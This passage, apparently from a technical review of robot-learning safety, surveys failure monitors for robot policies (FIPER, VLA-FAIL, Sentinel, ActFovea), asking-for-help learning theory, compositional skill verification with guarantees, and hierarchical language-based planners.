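*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the same measurement as ensemble disagreement if the networks are infinitely wide. When f and g have K outputs each, half their average squared error follows the same probability distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. The formula for that variance contains the training observations but not the actions paired with them. In this idealised setting, both scores therefore measure only how far a scene is from the data, and they would not change even if every demonstrator had done the task wrong. The proof does not cover networks of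 practical size.

The Mahalanobis distance uses numbers that the policy already computes. Just before its last layer, a network turns each observation into a long list of numbers called features. If z is the feature vector of a new observation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the feature vectors in the training data, the squared distance is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The covariance weights each deviation by how unusual it is. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to d² in the first and 0.25 in the second. d² also depends on which differences the features capture. A policy that never had to distinguish a laptop from a tray may give both nearly the same features.

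Action consistency requires no comparison with training scenes. Many policies plan a chunk of actions, execute the first few and then plan again, so two successive plans overlap. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, score the disagreement in the overlap. For one direction of movement, with n overlapping steps,

c = (1/(n·v)) Σᵢ |old plan at step i − new plan at step i|,

where v is the range of positions in the new plan's overlapping part, with a minimum value to prevent division by almost zero. They average c over the three directions. Dividing by v makes a given mismatch count for more during slow, precise work.

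Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 11 and 12 centimetres over the next three steps. If the new plan is 10.1, 11.1 and 12.1, c is 0.1/2 = 0.05. If the new plan is 10, 8 and 6, the average mismatch is 3, the range is 4 and c is 0.75. A good policy sometimes reverses its plan, so Seligmann and colleagues smooth the score, keeping 90% of the previous value and adding 10% of the new one. One reversal raises the smoothed score from 0.05 to 0.12, while ten in a row raise it to about 0.51.

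Agia and colleagues use a costlier version called STAC. Their policy's output is partly random, so at each planning step they sample a whole batch of plans and measure the statistical distance D between the old and new batches where they overlap. The score is the running total,

η = Σⱼ D(old plans at step j, new plans at step j),

which also catches a slight jitter that never stops. The drawback is that the total grows with time. Römer and colleagues found that running totals identify failed runs largely because those runs last longer, and so detect them late.

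### How well current detectors work

Agia and colleagues combined STAC with a vision-language model in a detector called Sentinel, and either one can raise the alarm. STAC checks for erratic motion. The vision-language model receives a description of the task, the time limit and a video of the run so far, and judges whether the robot is making progress.

In a simulated task where two robots close a box, Agia and colleagues changed the box's size and proportions, and the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that measured only how unusual the scene looked raised an alarm in every one of those successful runs. STAC raised an alarm in about 7% of them and detected 99% of the failures. When the policy mostly failed by making no progress, STAC alone detected 44% of failures and Sentinel detected 93%, but Sentinel's false alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. On a real robot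 pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Ten failures are too few to measure the detection rate precisely, because a detector that missed one failure in five would still detect all ten about 11% of the time.

The vision-language half of Sentinel looks weaker in a broader test. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on whether they could tell if a recorded attempt had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 77% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures identified and the share of successes identified. Guessing gives 50%. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where it depended on contact, such as whether a peg had stopped just short of its hole. When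 the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to classify the attempt as a success, the more dangerous mistake for a monitor. Longer reasoning didn't remove this bias, and models trained specifically to detect robot failures mostly did worse than general ones.

FIPER, the detector that Römer and colleagues built, is meant to avoid alarms about scenes that are strange but harmless. It applies random network distillation to the policy's internal description of the scene. It also samples many plans and measures their entropy, a measure of scatter that stays low when the plans form two tight clusters, even if the clusters are far apart, so the two mugs need not cause an alarm. FIPER sums each score over recent steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues tested this rule, and an alternative that raises an alarm when either score is high, on three simulated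 and two real tasks, setting each threshold in three ways.

| Threshold | Both required: failures detected | Both required: successes with no alarm | Either enough: failures detected | Either enough: successes with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band around the normal course of a run | 72% | 84% | 98% | 18% |
| One constant level | 59% | 87% | 93% | 43% |
| Separate level for each moment | 91% | 65% | 100% | 5% |

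FIPER's main result comes from the version with separate thresholds, which raises an alarm only when both signals cross theirs. Its balanced accuracy is 78%, compared with 69% for the best earlier method tested, and ranges from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. On average, the alarm comes 30% of the way through the time allowed. The proof that limits false alarms does not apply to separate thresholds, because a normal run has many chances to cross one. Römer and colleagues also chose the threshold type and the number of recent steps based on results from the same five tasks, so performance on a new task could be worse.

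VLA-FAIL, the detector from Seligmann and colleagues, makes the opposite choice and raises an alarm when either signal is high. One signal is the Mahalanobis distance, computed separately for each step of the plan, and the other is the smoothed consistency score. The consistency score works well when the robot moves jerkily, while the Mahalanobis distance does better when the robot repeats the same attempt endlessly. VLA-FAIL is also much faster than methods that sample 32 plans at every step, which were too slow to run live. It adds 1 to 2% to the time π0.5 or a smaller model, X-VLA, takes to choose its actions.

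Seligmann and colleagues tested both policies on six real tasks, with about 80 runs each. They summarised the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms in a score where 1 is perfect. VLA-FAIL scored between 0.63 and 1.00, and was more dependable across tasks than either of its two signals alone. Combining the signals could still lower the score on individual tasks. With π0.5 on a block task, consistency alone scored 0.95 and VLA-FAIL scored 0.81. They state that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, that it offers no formal guarantee, and that nobody should rely on it alone around people.

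*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these signals on the same simulated tasks, including some left out of the detectors' data. With the policy π0, balanced accuracy fell on the unseen tasks, from 79% to 63% for the Mahalanobis distance, from 71% to 52% for random network distillation, and from 62% to 49% for STAC. The paper's own detector, which learns from failed runs as well as successful ones, stayed at about 89%. This comparison supports using failure data where a laboratory can collect it safely, as in simulation, though that gives up part of the original appeal of monitoring. According to *SAFECAST* (2026), detectors whose thresholds were calibrated in one setting can warn late or not at all when the scenery or the wording of instructions changes.

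An engineer can specify that the robot stops when its unfamiliarity score passes 40, and can check that it does. But even if that threshold is well calibrated, the check does not establish a limit on harm, because a score of 40 has no fixed relation to outcomes such as broken glass or injured people.

### After the alarm

An alarm is useful only if enough time remains to act on it. The tests of Sentinel, FIPER and VLA-FAIL measured the alarms but not whether they helped avoid accidents. *FailureSpot* (2026), which tries to identify when a failure begins, leaves intervention and recovery to future work.

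Suppose the kitchen robot's arm starts to go wrong and will hit a shelf three seconds later, and the monitor takes one second to detect the problem. The remaining two seconds are enough for a stop that takes 0.2 seconds, but not for a remote operator who needs five seconds to look at the screen and take the controls. A fallback policy, such as a slow routine that puts the object down and retracts the arm, could start at once, but it has to work in the same unfamiliar scene that caused the alarm. If it learned from the same demonstrations as the main policy, it may be just as unreliable there. It is therefore sensible for an arm to stop before calling a person.

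If most alarms are false, an operator may soon stop checking them carefully. Suppose the robot clears 100 tables a day and would fail at five. At its headline rates, FIPER would raise about 38 alarms, four or five of them real. With the more cautious band, it would raise about 19, three or four of them real.

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after an alarm. The system uses the robot's joint angles and recent actions to calculate where the gripper should appear in the camera image and how the image should be changing. A mismatch suggests a problem with the images, their timing or the commands. The system then uses fixed rules to classify the problem and decide whether to carry on, move more slowly, replan sooner, repair the image or stop. If it repairs an image, it checks the resulting plan before the robot executes it.

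Yu and colleagues ran π0 on 40 simulated tasks, with 2,000 runs for each combination of method and disturbance.

| Disturbance | Success rate of π0 alone | Success rate with ActFovea |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| Gradual drift added to the planned actions | 83.1% | 90.1% |
| Camera images three frames late | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| Pattern laid over part of each image | 49.3% | 90.3% |

Simpler rules helped with one problem and made others worse. Replanning more often raised success under drift to 89.9%, almost as high as ActFovea's, but lowered it to 32.4% with the pattern. Another rule paused the robot whenever its images were out of date. When the images were always late, the robot stayed paused and completed no tasks.

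In another test, the cameras froze and kept sending the same image. Repair is impossible in that case because the robot has no new information about the scene. ActFovea stopped safely in all 2,000 runs, taking an average of two more small actions after it detected the problem, compared with 259 without its stopping mechanism. While holding still, ActFovea keeps the gripper's last command so the robot doesn't drop what it is carrying.

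These results are impressive, but the scoring somewhat favors ActFovea. The rule based on out-of-date images kept the arm still at 97% of its decisions during the freeze, yet Yu and colleagues counted all of its runs as unprotected failures because it never formally ended them. "Safe" here means that the robot stops moving, with no guarantee against a collision. More importantly, Yu and colleagues chose the four disturbances in advance and designed a response to each. The experiments show that a monitor can choose well between repairing and stopping for known kinds of fault. They provide much less evidence about hazards that nobody listed, such as a sleeping cat, which would leave the images, joint angles and actions consistent with each other.

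### When asking for help can work

A robot that asks a person about everything is safe but saves no labour. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether a learning system can ask less and less often without causing a catastrophe, defined as any harm that later good behaviour can't repair.

At each step t, the system observes a situation xₜ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all T steps is therefore the product of the payoffs. Small risks add up quickly in a product: a payoff of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps gives only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The system's regret is how much worse its chances are than the mentor's,

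R = Π μₜ(mentor's action) − Π μₜ(system's action).

Plaut and colleagues want both R and the share of steps on which the system asks the mentor to approach zero as T grows. The system never observes the payoffs, because in practice one can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

It therefore needs some way to apply an answer to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization: if the mentor's action in situation x′ is π(x′), then using it in a similar situation x costs little,

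|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations.

Their first theorem shows that, even with this assumption, any system that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe on some problems where the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. The wrong action carries a small risk that is greatest in the middle of the section.

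For example, suppose there are a million steps, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections, and L = 1. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, so the system has to guess on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about 450,000. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the expected number of catastrophes is about 11, and the chance of avoiding all of them is roughly 1 in 77,000. The proof uses an intermediate number of sections because with far fewer, the questions would cover them all, and with far more, local generalization would make each mistake almost harmless.

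The construction works because the mentor's behaviour can follow an unlimited number of unrelated rules. The positive theorem excludes this by assuming that the system knows a class of candidate policies that includes the mentor's and is learnable in a standard sense. One version requires the class to have finite VC dimension, meaning that the candidates can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers only on sets of situations up to some maximum size. It also requires that the situations not be concentrated too heavily on a few cases. A second version lets an adversary choose the situations but requires finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition.

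Under these conditions, a fairly simple algorithm makes both regret and the rate of queries to the mentor go to zero. It gives each candidate policy a weight, queries the mentor at random moments, and reduces the weight of candidates that disagree with the mentor's answers. At other times it picks a candidate according to the weights. Before acting on the candidate's choice, it finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that same action, and queries the mentor if that situation isn't similar enough. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one.

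Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to systems that must also do their job well. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A system can't tell which is which by reasoning alone, and trying one may be irreversible. With a mentor and local generalization, their algorithm's average reward approaches the mentor's, the rate of asking goes to zero, and nobody has to reset the system after an error. The algorithm is compared with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so early mistakes that permanently reduce the available reward still count against it.

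How quickly the questions become rarer depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. In the 2025 paper, the upper bound on the number of questions over T steps in the catastrophe-avoidance problem grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. An easy problem may need far fewer, but a robot's cameras produce descriptions with many more than ten dimensions.

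These theorems also assume an idealized mentor who is always available, follows a fixed policy and answers before anything goes wrong, unlike the operator who needs five seconds. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a system that learns from a careless one becomes about as careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe in some application, it may be better to avoid that application.

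The assumption about similarity is the harder one to check. Plaut and colleagues defend it with the example of X-rays, where a 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, they argue, a good description of the two cases would place them far apart. The system must be able to measure how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about, though it doesn't need the description itself. Random network distillation and the Mahalanobis distance are practical substitutes for this measure, but there is no proof that they satisfy the assumption. If the score rated the scene with the mug and its reflection as familiar, the assumption would fail and the robot would reach for the reflection without asking anyone.

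## Building behaviour from separately checked skills

Filters and monitors add checks around a learned policy without changing it. Other researchers instead split a long task into short skills, train and test each skill separately, and use a planner to order them. The idea comes from ordinary engineering, where a manufacturer tests a pump and a valve individually before installing them in the same machine.

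Suppose the kitchen robot clears a table by repeating five skills: drive to the table, pick up a dish, carry it to the dishwasher, place it in the rack and back away. An engineer who tests the placing skill alone can start every run with a wet plate at an awkward angle or a rack that is almost full, whereas tests of the whole task only cover the states that the first three skills happen to produce. The runs are also short, so small errors have less time to compound, and a failure shows which skill needs more training.

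The planner can also use only the skills on the list, so if none of them cuts food or opens the oven, no plan can include those steps. An inspector can read the whole list, but nobody can list everything a single large network might do.

### What counts as a skill

The usual formal definition of a skill is the option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option consists of a start set of states where the skill may begin, a policy that chooses actions while the skill runs, and a stopping rule. The robot's picking skill might start whenever the gripper is empty and a dish is within reach, and stop once the gripper holds a dish 10 centimetres above the table.

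Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, turn this definition into something engineers can check. They give each skill an entry set, an exit set and a time limit. A skill meets its specification if, from every state in its entry set, it reaches its exit set within the time limit with at least a stated probability p. If one skill's exit set overlaps another's entry set, the exit set must lie entirely inside that entry set, so that the same skills can follow from any state where the first skill succeeds.

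### From one requirement to many

Before any policy exists, the engineers define the entry sets, exit sets and time limits. They also set a requirement for the whole task, such as reaching the goal with a probability of at least 0.95.

Software then builds a high-level model called a parametric Markov decision process, which consists of states, the choices available in each state, and adjustable probabilities of moving between states. Each state represents all the real states in which the same skills can start, and two extra states represent the goal and failure. Choosing skill c leads to the next state with probability p_c and to failure with probability 1 − p_c.

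Next, the software works out how good each skill has to be. It solves the problem

minimise Σ p_c, such that some plan reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − δ,

where δ is the chance of failure that the engineers will accept. The solution contains both a plan and a required success rate for each skill. Skills that the plan doesn't use get a requirement of zero, so nobody spends time training them.

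The engineers then train the skill that is furthest below its requirement, using any learning algorithm, and measure how often it succeeds. The software solves the problem again with this measurement. It never sets a skill's requirement below what the skill already achieves, and once the skill's training budget is used up, it can't set the requirement any higher than what the skill achieved. The cycle ends when the predicted success rate is high enough or when no plan can meet the requirement.

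Neary and colleagues prove that if every skill meets its specification, then

P(the real system completes the task) ≥ P(the plan reaches the goal in the high-level model).

The proof considers the skills in the plan one at a time. When a skill succeeds, it ends in the next skill's entry set, and the next skill succeeds with at least its stated probability from every state in that set. The whole plan therefore succeeds with at least the product of the stated probabilities, without any assumption that the skills fail independently. One skill may end in a state that makes the next skill harder, but the next skill's stated probability holds even from the hardest state in its entry set.

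### The labyrinth

Neary and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a labyrinth. The robot had 12 skills, each for crossing a room. Some rooms contained lava, which ended the run, and one move in ten went wrong at random. The robot had to reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.95.

The software first planned the shortest route, which ran straight through the lava rooms, and trained only the skills used on that route. The skill for the top lava room needed a success rate of 0.97 but had reached only 0.88 when its training budget ran out. The software switched to a longer route that avoided the lava and used five skills, each of which needed a success rate of 0.99. The system met its overall target after fewer than 2 million training steps, and the predicted success rates closely matched the measured ones. A single policy trained on the whole task needed about 30 million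 steps. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because only the skill-based system received the entry and exit conditions in advance.

In a second version, the policies received only a small image of their surroundings. The lava skill did better, at 0.94, but the model predicted 0.91 for the whole task, and the software changed the route again. In a third version, the system had to roll a ball through the labyrinth under realistic physics. The skills met the target after 450,000 steps, while a single policy hadn't learned the task after 13 million.

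One test used six rooms arranged in four layouts. By the time the system reached the fourth layout, it already had every skill it needed. Before the system had taken a step there, the high-level model predicted that it would meet the 0.95 requirement. If this worked for real buildings, engineers could certify a robot for a new building by checking that they had already tested it in every type of room.

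### What the probabilities add up to

The same multiplication gives some sobering results for the kitchen robot. With five skills there are four hand-overs between them.

| Skills | Hand-overs | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.98 | All land in the next entry set | 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904 |
| Five at 0.99 | All land in the next entry set | 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951 |
| Five at 0.98 | One of the four misses one time in ten | 0.904 × 0.9 ≈ 0.81 |
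| Five at 0.98 | Each of the four misses one time in ten | 0.904 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.59 |

The robot may do better than the last two rows, since a skill can succeed from a state outside its entry set. But no test supports that, so every missed hand-over has to count as a failure in the guarantee.

High success rates also take many tests to establish. To be 95% confident that a skill succeeds at least 99% of the time, an engineer needs about 300 runs without a failure. A task made of five skills would therefore take 1,500 runs. Testing the whole task directly would take only 59 failure-free runs to show a 95% success rate with the same confidence. For a single fixed task, testing the skills separately takes more runs, though each run is shorter. It saves runs when the robot recombines its skills. Ten skills make 100,000 possible five-step plans, which nobody could test 59 times each, but 3,000 runs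 would cover the ten skills.

Those runs measure an average success rate, but the theorem requires the rate from the worst entry state. Neary and colleagues estimated each rate from 300 runs that started at random points in the entry set. Suppose the placing skill always fails when the plate is upside down but otherwise succeeds. If 2% of the test runs start with the plate upside down, the skill will score about 98%. If the carrying skill then starts turning almost every plate over, the placing skill will fail almost every time, even though both skills passed their tests. Neary and colleagues call their estimates rough, particularly for the rolling ball, which has infinitely many entry states.

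### What new conditions change

The fourth labyrinth had the same rooms as before in a new layout, so the old entry sets and success rates still applied. They may not apply in an unfamiliar kitchen.

A skill can end in a state outside the next skill's entry set. For example, the robot may pick up a wine glass by the stem when the placing skill's entry set covers only plates and mugs. The success rate can also be wrong inside the entry set. The condition "gripper empty and a dish within reach" can hold at a glass table at night, but the robot achieved its 0.98 success rate on wooden tables in daylight. If the engineers restricted the entry set to those conditions, the figure would be accurate, but the robot would have to recognise the glass table and refuse to start the skill there. Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism reliably detects when a skill has reached its exit set. On a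 robot with cameras, that mechanism is often another learned model.

Joining skills together changes the states they start from, even in familiar rooms. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied this problem in a grid of rooms where moving adversaries chase the robot. They trained policies to leave a room by a chosen door, then used a map of the rooms and estimates of each policy's performance to compute a planner that picks the door. The policies were too large for this calculation, so the training also produced a small model of each room, with a measurable error. The best planner has to remember which door the robot entered by, because that can determine which exits are safe.

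In training, the engineers choose where the robot starts in each room. In operation, the planner and the previous policy determine it. Delgrange and colleagues argue that in the worst case, the errors measured room by room say nothing about the error of the combined system. They can bound it if the training covers every state in which the robot might enter, but the bound contains the factor

κ = r^|S|,

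where |S| is the number of states and r is the largest ratio between how often a run starts in some state in operation and in training, or the reverse. If r is only 1.1 and there are 100 states, κ is nearly 14,000.

The combined controller used only four policies, one for each direction, and got through nine rooms in 55% of runs with one life and 70% with three. An ordinary learned policy failed to learn the way through, even with three lives and a reward for getting closer to the target. With 49 rooms and seven lives, the combined controller succeeded in only 3% of runs.

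The guarantee was much less useful. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, the measured errors of the room models ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. Even for the smallest error, the tightest limit that the single-room theorem can place on the gap between predicted and actual values is 48. Both values must lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 anyway. With nine rooms and three lives, the model predicted 0.43 on a measure that rewards reaching the target quickly, but the controller scored 0.01, although Delgrange and colleagues describe their predictions as close to what they observed.

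### Keeping a controller that already works

Another way to get a guarantee is not to rely on the learned skill at all. Game developers invented behaviour trees to control characters. A behaviour tree runs through checks in order of priority many times a second, and the results determine which controller acts. In *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, Sprague and Ögren (2018) show how to add a learned controller to a tree that already has a reliable one.

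The behaviour tree first checks whether the machine is too close to an unsafe state. If it is, a safety controller moves it away. The tree then checks whether the learned controller has used up its allotted time or energy. If it has, the older controller, which engineers designed from a model of the machine, completes the task. The learned controller acts only if neither of the other controllers is needed and the machine hasn't yet reached its goal.

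Sprague and Ögren prove that this system never enters the unsafe region and reaches its goal within

T + τ_S + τ_M,

where T is the time by which the learned controller must have finished or exhausted its budget, and τ_S and τ_M are the longest times that the safety controller and the model-based controller need. If these are 60, 5 and 90 seconds, the task takes at most 155 seconds, even if the learned controller achieves nothing.

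This is close to the Simplex architecture, with a deadline added. It guarantees that the machine both stays safe and finishes its task, whereas a safety filter alone guarantees only safety. The proof requires a safety controller that works from every state outside the unsafe region, and a model-based controller that can complete the task. Sprague and Ögren illustrate it by swinging a pendulum upright on a moving cart. Control engineers already had a suitable controller for that task, but nobody has one for clearing an arbitrary table. The learned part can make such a system faster, but it can't extend the guarantee to tasks that engineers couldn't already solve.

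### When the lower level follows imperfectly

In many machines, the upper level of control sends a target value and the lower level tries to match it. A drone's navigation policy might command a tilt of 10 degrees, and an attitude controller turns the drone to that angle. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) calculate how much safety is lost when the match is imperfect.

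They train the navigation policy in a simplified simulation where the drone takes on the requested tilt instantly. Let δ be the policy's allowed chance of leaving the safe area in that simulation. On the full drone, the tilt lags behind the request. Rabiei and colleagues assume that the average error e obeys

e_t ≤ α·e_(t−1) + β·(change in the request),

so a fraction α of the old error remains after each step, and every new request adds some more. They prove that the full drone stays in the safe area for the whole run with probability at least

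1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α),

where e₀ is the initial error, D is the total amount by which the requests change during the run, and L measures how strongly a tilt error affects the drone's movement.

With δ = 0.02, L = 0.1, e₀ = 0, β = 0.1 and D = 2, a quick attitude controller (α = 0.5) gives a guarantee of 0.94, and a sluggish one (α = 0.9) gives 0.78. If the policy also changes its output more often, so that D is 10, the value for the sluggish controller falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Long flights tend to have this problem because D is the sum of all the changes.

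In a simulation, Rabiei and colleagues commanded a drone to fly to a point on the edge of the safe area, from 100 starting positions for each setting of the attitude controller. The drone left the safe area only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped, which was also when the tracking error was largest. The results fit the pattern that the theorem predicts, but they don't show how tight the bound is.

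The attitude controller here is a standard one that engineers can analyse, and the difference between two angles is easy to measure. A learned policy told to "pick up the middle bowl" has neither advantage. If it takes the left bowl instead, there is no obvious way to measure the size of the error, and nothing ensures that the error shrinks with time.

### Robots that plan in words

Large robot models increasingly use words as the interface between planner and policy. SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, was an early example with a fixed list of skills. A language model rated how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a second learned model estimated its chance of success in the current scene. SayCan multiplied the two numbers and ran the skill with the highest product. For instance, a skill with a usefulness of 0.6 and a 0.1 chance of success would score 0.06, while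 one with a usefulness of 0.3 and a 0.8 chance of success would score 0.24 and be chosen over it.

Hi Robot, which Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, has no fixed list of skills. A vision-language model takes the camera images and the user's request and writes a short command in ordinary language, which a vision-language-action model (VLA) carries out. Users can interrupt with a correction, and the vision-language model then writes a new command. The company's π0.5 uses one network for both tasks. It first writes the next subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movements for it.

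Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, compared different ways of building such systems. They ran 1,000 trials of each type of task on a simulated two-armed robot. Long tasks combined several short ones, and reasoning tasks used indirect instructions, such as "put the object you pour coffee in on plate". They also had a real robot put 15 pieces of fruit on plates of the matching colour.

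| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks | Real fruit placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA without a planner | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Simple planner | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best planner | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

All three systems used the same VLA, so the large difference in their results came from the planner. The best planner's results in simulation are somewhat inflated, because it used the simulator's data to tell which objects were touching and to decide when to stop. It had also learned from a summary of ten earlier attempts at each task. The real robot used only what it could work out from its camera images, and it still did much better with the planner.

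The stopping rule mattered, as the theory of options suggests. Using a detector to judge whether the robot had completed the current command worked best, even when the detector made a moderate number of errors. Returning control to the planner every 4 to 8 seconds was a reasonable alternative. Having the planner predict how long each command would take worked worst. Planners did better when they could reason before answering, but larger planners did no better than small ones.

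Hu and colleagues repeated part of the study with π0.5 as the lower-level policy and a different planner, and the system succeeded in 73% of trials. After they trained π0.5 further on a single instruction, success fell to 32% because the policy had become less responsive to other instructions. This result matters most for separate checking because it means engineers who retrain a skill have to check it again with every command the planner might send, including commands whose behaviour they didn't mean to change.

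These experiments show that a hierarchy makes success more likely, but they don't establish a limit on what the robot does. Even the best system failed at a third of the long tasks, and Hu and colleagues measured only whether it completed each task, not what it did when it failed. The scenes were also static, so the study didn't test what happens when something moves while the planner is running.

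### A fixed list or open language

SayCan and Hi Robot both pass words to the lower level, but an inspector can conclude much more from a fixed list of skills than from free-form commands. If the list has 20 skills, the inspector knows every request the planner can make, can see test results for each skill, and can remove any that seems too dangerous. Restricting the planner to those 20 skills comes close to an inspectable boundary, because anyone can check the restriction in the code and a log would show a violation.

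The list limits which skills can be requested, but each skill is still a neural network that can send any command to the motors. Many skills also take an object as an argument, so "place the object in the dishwasher" may be on the list and still apply to a laptop. "Put the chopping board on the hob" and "turn on the hob" may each pass their tests, but together they start a fire. Twenty skills make 3.2 million five-step sequences, which is too many to test, but rules can still restrict them. A shield of the kind that Alshiekh and colleagues developed could prevent the robot from turning on the hob while anything but a pan is on it, provided the robot can tell what is there.

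When a command can be any sentence, testers can't list every possible request. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words makes 10¹⁵ five-word strings, and although most are nonsense, testers can only sample the rest. The inspector can still read the log and see that the planner sent the command to pick up the laptop before the arm did so. A program could also check each command before the arm moves, but a rule against the word "knife" wouldn't stop "pick up the sharp thing". Testers also need separate tests of whether the arm does what the command says.

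Designers can also combine free-text commands with a small set of possible actions. For one experiment, Hu and colleagues wrote a simulated controller that received free text from the planner but did nothing if it couldn't parse the command. This kept the set of actions small, but a robot built this way ignores useful requests that the designers didn't foresee, so it loses the flexibility that made open language attractive.

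### Skills without names

Every system described so far uses skills that people named. A learning algorithm can also discover its own skills, which saves the designers work but makes the skills harder to inspect. In *Robustly Learning Composable Options in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues use skill chaining, which works backwards from the goal. The first skill learns to reach the goal from nearby. A classifier learns to identify the states from which this skill usually succeeds, and that region becomes the target of a second skill. The process repeats until some skill's region includes the robot's starting point.

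These regions keep changing during training. If the first skill fails a few times, its entry region shrinks, which changes the second skill's target, and the change can pass down the whole chain. Bagaria and colleagues reduce the problem by using two classifiers for each skill. A permissive one determines where the robot may try the skill, and a strict one provides a stable target for the skill before it. They also train each policy to reach any point in its target region, so it can adapt when the region moves. With these changes, a simulated four-legged robot learned to cross mazes where the earlier version of the method and policies without skills had failed.

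The skills are designed to fit together, but their boundaries need not match human concepts, because training rewards the robot for reaching the goal however the task is divided. One skill's entry condition might be "the states from which policy 4 usually reaches the region where policy 3 usually works". In an open area with the goal in the middle, these regions formed roughly concentric rings, which a person can see on a map. For a kitchen robot, such a region would be a shape in a space of thousands of camera features. An engineer could watch the skill run and label it "pick up a dish", but the label would describe only the runs they had watched.

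## Fixing the problem in training

Many people who train policies would rather prevent mistakes than contain them with filters and monitors, but they disagree about how. Most developers of home robots and some of driverless cars want to broaden the training data until very little falls outside it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards, have worked on keeping the policy close to the situations and actions already in its data.

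### Broadening experience

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end driving systems, in which one neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Older designs combined many specialised models, such as one that detected pedestrians and another that noticed when a light turned green, so engineers had to know in advance what would matter. A network trained on enough driving could learn things that nobody thought to specify, and the companies say their systems are capable of humanlike reasoning. Waymo, which has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, objects that purely end-to-end systems don't meet its safety standard at its scale.

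Physical Intelligence makes the same case for robots. Its π0.7 policy learned from many kinds of robot, from videos of people, and from earlier policies' own attempts, including poor ones. Labels for speed and quality let the policy learn from poor attempts without imitating them. When the company's researchers asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it did part of the job after a few false starts, and it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers searched the training data for the source of this ability and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some data from a different type of robot. They think the rest probably came from images and text on the web.

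In the most direct test of the argument, Physical Intelligence trained versions of its earlier π0.5 policy on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 homes. Each version got the same number of distinct examples, so only the number of homes differed. Each then had to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed in mock homes that were not in its training data. Performance generally improved with the number of homes. The version trained on 104 homes did about as well as a comparison policy whose training data included the test homes.

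For these tasks, training on 104 other homes worked about as well as training on the test homes, which is strong evidence that broad training data helps. But both policies did much worse when the researchers left out the recordings from other robots and the web data. The policy also learned to pick up new objects faster when they were of familiar kinds. Some problems persisted, including unfamiliar drawer handles and spills hidden behind the robot's own arm.

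*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports the newest comparable result. Xiaomi's researchers collected recordings from people using handheld grippers, which are cheaper to gather than robot data because no robot is needed. They pre-trained policies on different amounts of these recordings, gave each the same further training on robots, and tested them on four household tasks they had practised, but in new rooms and with new objects. Success rose from 26% with no handheld recordings to 53% with about 2,500 hours, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. A model twice as large reached 79%.

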